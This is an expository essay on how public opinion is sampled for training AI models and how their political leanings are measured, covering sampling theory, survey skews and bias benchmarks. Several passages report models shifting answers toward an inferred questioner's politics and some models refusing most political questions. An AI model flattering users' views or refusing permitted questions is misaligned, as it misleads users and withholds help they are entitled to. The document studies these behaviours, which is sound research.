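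When every issue has a yes-or-no answer, Qiu's majority rule picks the platform that agrees with the most pairs. With enough platforms to choose from, however, one of them may match the sample by luck and fit the population badly. Qiu therefore asks how many pairs make every platform's agreement with the sample fall within ε of its agreement with the population, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. It is enough to have

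|S| ≥ (c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)),

where |S| is the number of pairs, c is a constant and V is the VC dimension of the candidate space. The chosen platform then agrees with the population almost as well as the best one available, falling short by at most 2ε.

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, V, measures how flexible the candidate space is. It is the largest number of issues on which the available platforms include every possible combination of answers. If the only platforms are "left on everything" and "right on everything", V is 1, because neither combines a left answer on one issue with a right answer on another. If a model can mix its answers freely on 20 issues, V is 20. For an error of 5 points and 95% confidence, the formula requires 30 times as many pairs when V is 20 as when V is 1.

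A little data may therefore be enough to choose between two ideologies but not to find the mixture of positions that fits the public best. Restricting the model to the two ideologies would make the choice more reliable, but both may fit badly. If majorities lean left on ten of twenty issues and right on the other ten, a left-wing or right-wing ideology would each contradict the majority on half the issues.

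The formula is hard to apply to a language model. Qiu doesn't give a value for c, so the formula can be used to compare two cases but not to calculate how many people to ask. Nobody knows V for a large language model either. If training could produce any combination of answers to any number of questions, V would be infinite and no sample would be large enough to satisfy the bound. Qiu also derives a bound for a finite list of issues with several possible answers each, where the required sample grows roughly in proportion to the number of issues. *Generative Social Choice* (2023), which describes a way to pick a few statements that represent a population's range of opinion, also needs a finite VC dimension for one of its guarantees.

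A model's earlier training leaves tendencies that limit how later training can change it. Qiu counts these tendencies as limits on the candidate space, so less data may be enough. But they also help determine how the model answers questions the public never answered, and if they lean to one side, those answers probably will too. Experiments described later test how far the effects of training on a narrow set of answers spread to other topics.

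Choices between chatbot replies have a similar gap when the replies are too alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, using everyday prompts and replies chosen to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. When language models wrote the replies, a set of four included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time, on average. A bereaved user might want comfort that mentions their faith, but if all four replies are secular, adding more raters won't reveal that preference. Asking a model to write four replies that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%.

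### Arrow's problem survives a larger sample

Qiu also proves a version of Arrow's theorem for sampled preferences, again for issues with three or more possible answers. It keeps two of Arrow's conditions, that the rule must follow unanimous preferences and that it must ignore other answers when ranking A and B. It adds a third, that the rule must settle on one order of A and B unless the public is exactly tied between them. Each condition only has to hold with a probability that approaches one as the sample grows, but no rule can satisfy all three for every population. The theorem doesn't need Arrow's ban on a dictator as a separate condition, because the rule treats people as interchangeable.

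The proof shows how a minority ends up in control. Suppose two thirds of the public prefer A to B, and the rule ranks A above B. Now suppose two ninths rank the answers A, B, C, four ninths rank them C, A, B, and the remaining third rank them B, C, A. The rule still ranks A above B, so it must rank either A above C, which only the two ninths want, or C above B, which only the four ninths want. Either way, a minority overrules everyone else. Under the conditions kept from Arrow, that minority then decides the ranking of every pair among the three answers. But another minority of the same size could want the opposite ranking, and the rule can't satisfy both. A similar argument applies if the rule instead ranks B above A, as the remaining third prefer.

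This version allows every combination of rankings. Qiu's stronger theorem covers models whose answers to different questions constrain each other. It shows that the impossibility remains if, on at least one issue, three answers can be ranked in any order without changing the rest of the platform. None of these theorems, including Arrow's original, applies to yes-or-no questions.

### When the wrong people answer

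Qiu's bound assumes that the people in the data are random draws from the population. Suppose half the public leans left and half leans right, but a survey recruits 70 people on the left for every 30 on the right. If 60% of the left and 30% of the right support a basic income, true support is 45%, but the survey estimate is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%. A chatbot trained on the survey's majority answer would answer "yes" although most of the public says "no".

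Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is 3 points, so a careful researcher would at least consider the result too close to call. With 100,000, the margin shrinks to 0.3 points and the survey looks conclusive.

The error is the excess of left-leaning people multiplied by the difference between the two sides, or 0.2 × 30 = 6 points. This matters when distinguishing political opinions from behaviour preferences. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) asked Americans about rules for AI assistants. Their rules on medical advice had the support of 78% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans, so the same 70–30 skew between those parties would have shifted the result by less than one point. Their rules on vaccine information had the support of 87% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans,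 so the shift would have been 3 points.

The usual remedy for a skewed sample is reweighting. In the basic-income example, each left-leaning answer would count 50/70, or about 0.71 times, and each right-leaning answer 50/30, or about 1.67 times. The weighted result is 45%, the correct figure. Reweighting loses some precision, since 1,000 answers weighted this way are only as precise as about 840 unweighted ones.

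Reweighting a sample by political leaning works only if the right-leaning people who took part resemble those who didn't. If 40% of right-leaning participants support a basic income, compared with 30% of all right-leaning people, the weighted result still overstates the right's support by 10 percentage points, and researchers can't detect the error from the survey alone. They also need to know which traits matter and how common they are in the population.

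Konya and colleagues had this problem even though their sample roughly matched the country on party, age and gender. Their participants were much keener on AI than respondents to a national Pew survey, and people who were keen on AI were more likely to support the medical rules.

| Attitude to AI | Support the medical rules | Share of participants | Share in Pew's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 87% | 31% | 10% |
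| Equally excited and concerned | 78% | 43% | 36% |
| More concerned than excited | 54% | 26% | 52% |

Support among the participants was 75%. Weighting the three groups by Pew's figures lowers it to about 66%, still a clear majority. This correction is valid only if Pew's figures are exact, attitudes hadn't changed since its survey, and the sample needs no other adjustment. The last condition is doubtful, because 41% of the participants had no religion, compared with 24% of the population, and only 7% were Hispanic, compared with 19%. For behaviour preferences, then, participants' attitudes to AI may matter more than the balance of parties among them.

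Ideology depends on which positions people hold together, so correct averages are also not enough to study it. *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* compared samples on a well-known effect, in which people answer differently when asked about "welfare" than when asked about help for "the poor". Reweighting recovered the average effect even in low-quality samples, but not the differences between groups. A developer could therefore estimate national support for a basic income correctly and still misjudge who supports it.

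### Who answers online panels

Most people who give feedback on AI come from online panels that anyone can join. Prolific, the service that Stray and colleagues used, offers a "representative" US sample matched on age, sex and party, and another matched on age, sex and region. Neither sample is matched on religion or attitudes to AI.

The Sentience Institute, a non-profit that studies attitudes to AI and other possible minds, compared a Prolific sample with a nationally representative one. The Prolific sample was close to census figures for age and sex, but it was more educated, more liberal and more experienced with AI. Its participants also saw less risk in AI, even after the researchers controlled for demographic differences, so reweighting the sample by demographics would not have removed that gap.

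Samples in recent studies of how people respond to AI have similar political skews. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a British sample matched the census on sex to within a percentage point, but 49% of the participants sided with Labour, which had won 34.5% of the vote in the 2024 election. That gap is large, though an election is an imperfect benchmark because many adults don't vote. In the American sample of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), 43% leaned Democratic and 26% Republican.

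The skew doesn't always favour the left. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) asked people whether they would join a survey panel that combines humans and AI. Those who said they probably would were more positive about AI, more often male and somewhat further right than those who said they probably wouldn't. So there can be no standard correction for "online people", and a developer has to check each sample.

Courtney Kennedy, Pew Research Center's head of survey methods, explains in its *Q&A* on threats to polling that people who rush through surveys for the money tend to answer "yes" or "approve". Chatbots could do the same on a larger scale. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, but around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded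 the study and hasn't released its detection tool, so outside researchers can't check the result. If 16% of a survey's responses were automatic approvals, true support of 45% would appear as 54%.

Random recruitment avoids much of this, at a higher cost. Pew recruits by post, writing to randomly selected home addresses. Kennedy says that open panels can match such surveys on the average opinion of all adults but have produced serious errors for young adults and for rare views. Random selection doesn't fully solve the problem, because many of the people selected don't reply. Ipsos (2026), a polling company, reports that its long-running KnowledgePanel differs from outside benchmarks by 3.3 points on average, after weighting first for each person's chance of selection and then for non-response. Ipsos is now re-examining the panel's methods, partly because pollsters worry that political attitudes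 affect who joins and who answers.

Weighting a sample cannot represent people who are missing from it altogether. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams, including Konya and colleagues, $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), most teams had serious difficulty recruiting people with little access to digital technology. Language was another barrier. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, held discussions in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, but the available speech-recognition tools transcribed them poorly. Konya and colleagues accept that their method suits only populations that are mostly online and comfortable with technology.

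A group can also take part fully and still not show up in the results. In every session, Konya and colleagues found a few people who thought it was wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, but the majority outvoted them. Breaking support down by age, religion or party, as the team did, doesn't necessarily reveal such a group, because its members may have only that opinion in common.

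### How long an answer lasts

OpenAI reports that many of the grant teams found public opinion changing often, "even day-to-day". It doesn't say how large the changes were, and some may have been sampling error. Two random samples of 300 people, about the size of the groups that Konya and colleagues used to draft their rules, can easily differ by up to 8 points without anyone changing their mind.

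Asking the same people again is a better test of whether their answers are stable. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) had participants choose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 choices, six of which came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions over up to two weeks, answers to the repeated questions varied between 6% and 20% of the time on average. Answers varied more on the harder choices, which had more considerations on each side. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier study of the same kind of decision, repeated its questions in ten sessions over two weeks because most researchers ask only once and assume that the answers are stable.

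A survey's overall result can be stable even when individuals answer inconsistently. If everyone gave the opposite of their usual answer one time in ten, measured support for a basic income would move only from 45% to 46%, but support for a rule that 90% of people favour would drop to 82%. Random inconsistency therefore reduces a large majority more than it changes a near-even split, which is one reason surveys may understate how much people agree about a chatbot's behaviour.

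Inconsistency makes individual people harder to model. When Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's choices, the error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for participants with the least stable choices than for those with the most stable. With a single model trained on everyone's pooled answers, the difference was 5 points. Some participants also relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired, and their choices alone can't show which. A developer would want to follow changes that came from working out what mattered and ignore those that came from tiredness.

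People's answers also depend on what they have just seen or done. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses instructions that 1,500 English-speaking online workers wrote for an imagined chatbot, and warns that recent media coverage probably influenced them. In the sessions run by Konya and colleagues, support for a set of rules rose every time after participants had evaluated its clauses one by one. The resulting figures describe people who have studied the rules, which is arguably what a developer should want, but the rest of the public hasn't studied them. The participants also seemed to expect further change, since on average 85% supported a clause requiring regular updates to the rules.

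## How political leaning is measured, and what existing models show

A developer who trains a model on the public's answers still has to measure its political outlook. Researchers have built several tests for this, mostly for ordinary commercial models. Some record the political opinions a model chooses when it has to pick one, while others judge its behaviour, such as whether it helps both sides equally well. A model can look partisan on an opinion test and balanced on a behaviour test, which explains much of the apparent contradiction between published findings.

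### Comparing a model with survey respondents

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls. It includes the answers of American adults, which researchers can break down into 60 groups by traits such as party, age, income and religion. The researchers give a model each question with lettered options and record the probability it assigns to each letter. They treat those probabilities as the model's distribution of opinion and compare it with the distribution of people's answers.

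The score for each question is

1 − W/(N − 1),

where N is the number of options and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of shifting along the scale that turns one spread into the other. Suppose everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale that ends in "not at all". A model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 0.67, while a model that always answers "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0. The average over all questions is the model's representativeness, either of the whole public or of one group.

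On this measure, a model scores higher for matching how a group's answers are distributed than for always giving the majority answer. If 60% of a group answer yes and 40% answer no, a model that always answers yes scores 0.6, but one that answers yes half the time scores 0.9.

The 2023 results are now history, but they shaped the debate. They compared models that had only learned to predict text, such as OpenAI's davinci, with models that OpenAI had also trained on human feedback, such as text-davinci-003:

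| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Among the political groups, davinci's answers were closest to those of moderates, and text-davinci-003's were closest to those of liberals. The closest income group was the poorest for davinci and the richest for text-davinci-003. OpenAI's feedback-trained models also matched well-educated people best. But text-davinci-003 was further than davinci from every group in the table, including liberals. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. Santurkar and colleagues call this close to a caricature of liberals, because real liberals disagree with each other.

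The people who supplied the feedback may explain the shift. OpenAI had reported that its raters were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. People over 65 were also among the groups that every model matched badly. OpenAI's production data is not public, so the link is a guess.

Santurkar and colleagues also checked whether the best-matching group stayed the same from topic to topic, which is closer to a test for ideology. For text-davinci-003, the same group matched best on 57.5% of topics, averaged over traits such as religion, income and political outlook. The model's answers leaned liberal with many exceptions. For example, its answers on religion were closest to those of conservatives. The researchers describe the models' views overall as a patchwork.

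### Questionnaires and the person who seems to be asking

The Political Compass Test has 62 statements to agree or disagree with. It places the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the test because it makes models easy to compare, but acknowledges that fixed options leave out the reasoning a model would give in an open answer.

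Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that 96.3% of their models fell in the left-libertarian quadrant, as Barmettler (2026) reports in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*. Closed commercial models also scored markedly more progressive on cultural questions than models that anyone can download.

Critics object that the answers depend on the test's format. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) describes earlier work in which models reversed their answers after small changes in wording, or when they could answer freely. In its own experiments, compass scores also moved after fine-tuning, often in directions that made little sense. A developer who compares scores before and after training therefore needs to rule out a change in how the model handles the test. Barmettler notes, however, that in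 the work of Sakhawat and colleagues, wording explained under 2% of the variation in scores, while the choice of model explained over 90%. Both findings can be true if rewording reverses individual answers but mostly preserves the ranking of models.

The questioner's apparent identity can change models' answers much more. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the 500 Pew questions that most divide Democrats from Republicans. Without any introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the figure fell to 14–43%. An introduction from a progressive Democrat raised it to 85–93%. The rise was smaller than the fall partly because a figure that starts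 at 70–77% can rise by at most 23–30 points.

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models treat an unidentified questioner as an academic who expects a left-leaning answer. When they asked the models to describe the questioner, 94% of replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked which option the questioner wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' option 75% of the time. Introducing the questioner as a university auditor changed little, which fits this explanation but also a simpler one, in which the models lean left by default and shift toward a user's views when the user states different ones. A model's description of what a questioner wants is weak evidence of what caused its answer.

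Under either explanation, none of these models expresses the same ideology to everyone. Each user may still get answers with a fairly consistent ideology, since the self-described conservative gets right-leaning answers on most of the 500 questions. A model trained on citizens' answers could do the same, and a test with a single anonymous questioner would not detect it.

### Counting refusals and forbidding them

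Many chatbots decline to take sides, and a researcher has to decide how to score that. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) measures mirroring, the extent to which a model's answers follow the user's own outlook, and compares two ways of treating refusals. The researchers either leave them out or score them as the midpoint of the scale, on the reasoning that a reader takes a middle position from a both-sides answer. On abortion, where 0 would mean no mirroring, the results are:

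| Model | Refusals left out | Refusals scored as the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.53 | 0.36 |
| GPT | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Grok | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Mistral | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Claude | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Whether DeepSeek or GPT mirrors its users most depends on how refusals are scored. Scoring them as the midpoint can make a model seem to mirror its users more. Google's Gemma mostly refused climate questions from sceptical users, and its other answers were well above the midpoint. Scoring the refusals this way raised its mirroring score on climate from 0.20 to 0.69, although the answers it actually gave varied much less. Leaving refusals out means judging a usually balanced model only by the occasions when it took a side. Researchers would do better to report both figures, along with how often the model refuses users on each side.

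Other tests forbid refusal. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report on a test covering nearly 500 races in the US midterm elections. Convovo, a research and design studio, told two models to name one candidate in each race without hedging. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. GPT chose the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

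OpenAI objected that Convovo had used a developer interface and that ChatGPT users see something different. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) supports the objection. In the days before the vote, 160 Americans put the same election questions to ChatGPT from their own accounts. When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers. When it could draw on a user's earlier conversations, its answers shifted toward that user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The shift came mainly from what the answers emphasised.

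A forced choice therefore reveals a preference that almost never appears in answers to ordinary users. That preference still matters if it affects which arguments are included in a balanced answer, but the 97% figure does not measure how often ChatGPT's ordinary answers promote Democrats.

### Votes on real proposals

Questionnaires contain a few dozen hand-picked statements. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, instead used motions on which parliaments had voted: 2,701 from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They gave each model only the part of each motion that proposes action, asked it to vote for or against (with abstention allowed in Spain), and compared its votes with each party's. They also estimated how the parties' votes relate to experts' ratings of the parties'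 ideology, and used that relationship to place the models and parties on the same ideological map.

In all three countries the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing parties, such as the Dutch PVV, Norway's Progress Party and Spain's Vox. On the map they were economically centre-left in the Netherlands and Norway, and between the moderate left and the centre in Spain. On the Dutch map's scale from liberal to traditional values, the models scored about 5 to 6, near moderate Christian parties, while progressive parties scored about 1 to 2. This doesn't fit the paper's description of the models overall as culturally progressive.

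The models tested were mostly small or old. They were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, small open models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Falcon and DeepSeek families, and one Norwegian and one Spanish model. Rewording the instruction flipped some of the smaller models' votes but few of the GPT models' votes, and it did not change the overall pattern.

A model can also agree with a party because it tends to vote one way. If one party supports 80% of motions and another supports 40%, a model that always votes "for" will agree with them 80% and 40% of the time, whatever the motions contain. Chen and colleagues ran another test that is less open to this problem. They kept the motion the same and changed only the party named as its proposer. Support fell most consistently when they named a party on the right. GPT-4o mini showed this strongly in all three countries, whereas Llama 2 became more supportive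 in Spain whichever party they named.

Barmettler found that newer models showed different political leanings on a Swiss voter questionnaire and on Swiss referendums. He gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find like-minded candidates, and all of them were to the left of the parliament's average position. He then gave eight leading models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, official summaries of 48 national referendums and asked them to vote. These eight had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party on the questionnaire, but on the referendums they agreed with the Centre party 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it would vote.

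Two of the models mainly voted against change. Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Mistral's answers were also consistent across Switzerland's four national languages only 50% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-5.4. Barmettler excluded a ninth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, because it refused to answer 98% of the questions in the main test.

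The apparent centrism may partly come from memorized results. GPT-5.4 matched the public's decision on 47 of the 48 referendums, including 92% of those in which the winning side got 55% or less. The votes took place between 2021 and 2026, and the prompts included their titles and dates, so the model may have reproduced many of the results from its training data. A model that repeats results will look centrist wherever the centrist parties tend to win.

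### Judging whole answers

People mostly encounter a chatbot's politics in its written answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Across 180,126 judgements, Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that they saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

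A simple instruction to be neutral significantly reduced the slant that people perceived, especially among Republicans. At least part of the lean is therefore a default that a developer can change without retraining. Ratings of slant can miss omissions, though, because readers can't notice that an argument is missing if they have never heard it. These ratings also differ from the approval ratings in Stray's equal-approval standard, since a reader may approve of an answer they find slanted.

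More recent work on open-ended writing found less of a lean. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. The texts included analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts. The researchers classified each text as for, against or neutral, then compared the results with the positions of Swedish parties. Most models were near the middle, and GPT mainly wrote balanced texts. Grok differed clearly from the others on migration, crime and gender. A model can be near the middle without writing neutral texts, since leans on different issues can cancel out.

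The laboratories have built their own tests, which use one language model to grade another. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one essay in favour of a Democratic policy and one in favour of its Republican counterpart. A pair counts as even-handed if the two replies are equally thorough, engaged and well supported. The share of even-handed pairs was 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

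This ranking partly reflects differences in how the models were set up. Anthropic tested Claude with the standing instructions from its own website, which ask for even-handedness, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded the replies. GPT-5, as a second grader, agreed with it 92% of the time, compared with the 85% agreement that Anthropic found in a similar test with human raters. This shows that the two models apply the criteria similarly, but they could share a bias. They disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

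OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers 100 topics with five questions each, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 (unbiased) to 1 (very biased), OpenAI's older models scored up to 0.138, and the two versions of GPT-5 scored about 30% lower. Strongly worded liberal questions drew more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones.

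OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is a poor measure of bias in the ones that do. If one response in 100 were political, up to 1% of those could be biased.

Even-handedness tests suit behaviour preferences, because they check whether a model does what people of different politics want from it. They reveal little about which side the model would choose, since a model can write equally good essays for both parties and still favour one. Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness, and a later version, Grok 4.7, chose Republicans in 92% of forced answers, though the two versions may differ.

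### A narrower range than the public's

Models also resemble one another more than people do. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people and scored them on two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to self-expression. They also had 21 models give free-form answers in English to the survey's requests. Nearly all the models' scores fell in the quadrant that combines secular values with self-expression, compared with 41% of people's scores.

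Some of the spread among people is noise, because each person's score averages fewer requests than a model's, but noise cannot explain why all 21 models are on the same side of the public's centre. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted toward traditional values and security. These values correlate with political divisions but are not identical to them, so the result is more direct evidence of a shared cultural outlook than of a party preference.

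The narrow range limits what a model can learn in any later training. A reward model learns only from differences between the replies that raters see. When raters see only secular replies, as in the earlier example of the bereaved user, the model has to extrapolate the score of a religious reply from unrelated comparisons. Giving religious raters more weight would not make that score more accurate.

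Zhang and colleagues confirmed this in training. They had a language model play raters who consistently favoured one value, then applied four common training methods. When the candidate replies came from ordinary sampling, the fine-tuned models expressed the favoured value more strongly than the original model only about half the time, which is close to chance. This held even when the replies came from 21 different models. The figure rose to around 70–90% when one model wrote sets of deliberately varied replies. The models were able to express the missing values but rarely did so unprompted.

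### Matching every question and missing the ideology

A model can match the public's distribution of answers on every question and still misrepresent the public. Suppose half of the public supports a basic income and half supports gun control. The two halves might be the same people, in which case one opinion perfectly predicts the other, or the two opinions might be unrelated. A model that answers yes to each question half the time gets a perfect OpinionQA score in both cases.

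Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested for this gap with 193 questions from the World Values Survey. A marginal distribution is the spread of answers to a single question. The researchers tried two ways of making Phi-3, a small language model, answer like ten groups, including liberals, conservatives, Germans and older people. They asked it to play a member of each group, and they used versions fine-tuned on what members of each group had written on Reddit.

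Fine-tuning brought the spread of answers closer to the real one for every group. It did better than role-playing on single questions but worse on the correlations between them. Two questions are correlated here if groups with high scores on one also have high scores on the other. The researchers compared the pattern of correlations among people with the pattern in the model's answers, where 1 would be a perfect match. The fine-tuned versions scored 0.09 and the role-playing model 0.16, while two random halves of the human sample matched each other at 0.999. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 broad topics, the fine-tuned versions fell to −0.02 and role-playing rose to 0.24.

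The figures may not carry over to larger models. They also describe averages for ten overlapping groups, not individual people, and the model answered each question separately, so no simulated person completed the whole survey. The gap between the two kinds of match is still a serious problem for anyone looking for an ideology, because an ideology consists of those connections between answers. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ceron and colleagues that distinguished between favouring particular policies and having a consistent outlook. Most of the existing models it tested favoured particular policies, but the evidence was too weak to show a consistent outlook across subjects.

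A model could also fail in the opposite way, by taking the left's position on everything in half of its conversations and the right's position on everything in the other half. If the public were evenly split on every question, the model's answers would match public opinion exactly, but each user would get answers from only one side. To detect this, a tester has to ask many questions within one conversation and check whether the early answers predict the later ones.

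## Experiments that train on principles written by the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to write and vote on principles for a chatbot's constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting model, which the researchers believe was the first language model trained on principles that members of the public had chosen together. They asked participants only how they wanted a chatbot to behave, so the experiment tests whether agreement on behaviour is enough to keep an ideology out of the model.

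### From 1,127 suggestions to 75 principles

The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company and matched them to the population on age, gender, income and region, but not on party. They admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read a news article about it in the past four months. In pilots without this screen, people had submitted off-topic or meaningless text. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But far more people have heard of a product than have both read and talked about it. The participants were probably more interested in AI than the average American, and in the sessions run by Konya and colleagues, people's attitudes to AI made a large difference to which rules they supported.

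Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They did not discuss the statements with each other. To show what a usable rule looks like, the researchers supplied 21 seed statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person.

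The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that no constitution could fulfil, such as access to up-to-date news. That left 275 statements.

Polis then grouped the participants by how they had voted. The software maps people along the two dimensions on which their votes differ most and looks for clusters, and here it found two. These opinion groups have no party labels, and Huang and colleagues chose not to break the votes down by demographic traits, partly to protect privacy. Agreement between the groups is therefore not evidence that Democrats and Republicans agreed.

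*It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of Polis conversations, found that the software's random starting point rarely affects the grouping. Repeated runs gave identical results in 97.8% of cases. The number of groups is harder to choose, even with good data, and can affect which statements succeed.

### Group-aware consensus

The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies a statement's approval rates across the opinion groups:

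GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …

Each P is the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees with statement s. The score is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if nobody in one of the groups agrees. Group size does not affect the score.

The table shows how this works for a population split into groups of 65% and 35%. The last column gives max-min bridging agreement, an alternative score that Konya and colleagues used. It is the approval rate in the group that approves least.

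| Approval in larger group | Approval in smaller group | Overall approval | Group-aware consensus | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 79% | 0.475 | 50% |
| 78% | 78% | 78% | 0.61 | 78% |
| 99% | 74% | 90% | 0.73 | 74% |
| 84% | 84% | 84% | 0.71 | 84% |

An ordinary vote would put the first statement ahead of the second, by 79% to 78%. Group-aware consensus reverses that order because half of the smaller group doesn't support the first statement. But because it multiplies the groups' levels of support, strong support in one group can make up for weaker support in the other. The third statement ranks above the fourth, although a quarter of the smaller group doesn't support it. Max-min would rank the fourth higher.

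To set the cut-off, Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number. The last statement to qualify scored 0.723. If two groups approved of a statement equally, each would need about 85% approval to reach that score, so only the third statement in the table would qualify.

The cut-off has no democratic justification, since it depends on the length of a company document. Small errors in the scores also matter, because the median statement scored 0.70, just below the cut-off. Each surviving statement received at most about 140 votes on average. If the smaller group was 35% of the participants, it cast about 49 of those votes, so its approval rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Some statements near the cut-off must have qualified or failed by chance.

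Participants still broadly agreed with one another. On the median statement, the gap between the shares voting "agree" and "disagree" was about 75 percentage points, which is the gap if, for example, 85% agree, 10% disagree and 5% pass. The researchers merged overlapping statements and reworded them into 75 principles, written as instructions to a model. About half of the ideas also appear in Anthropic's constitution. The public's version puts more emphasis on objectivity, presenting all sides, and serving people with disabilities.

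### What the constitution changed

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping the data, settings and random seeds the same. Both were the size of Claude Instant, a small commercial model of the time.

The two models performed almost identically on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Human raters found them about equally helpful but judged Anthropic's version slightly less harmful, by 22 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons.

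The models differed more on BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes to answer questions when the context leaves the answer open. The public model was less biased on all nine dimensions tested, especially on disability and physical appearance. The emphasis on accessibility may explain the improvement on disability.

Changing the constitution did not measurably change which political groups the model resembled more closely on the OpinionQA survey questions. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) reports that both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives, by a small but statistically significant margin.

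The public model also resembled every political group less than Anthropic's version did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model refused to answer more often, usually saying that it preferred not to give subjective opinions. Principles about impartiality would encourage such refusals, which lower the score for every group because people who take surveys mostly choose an answer. The same reluctance to guess might have helped the model on BBQ.

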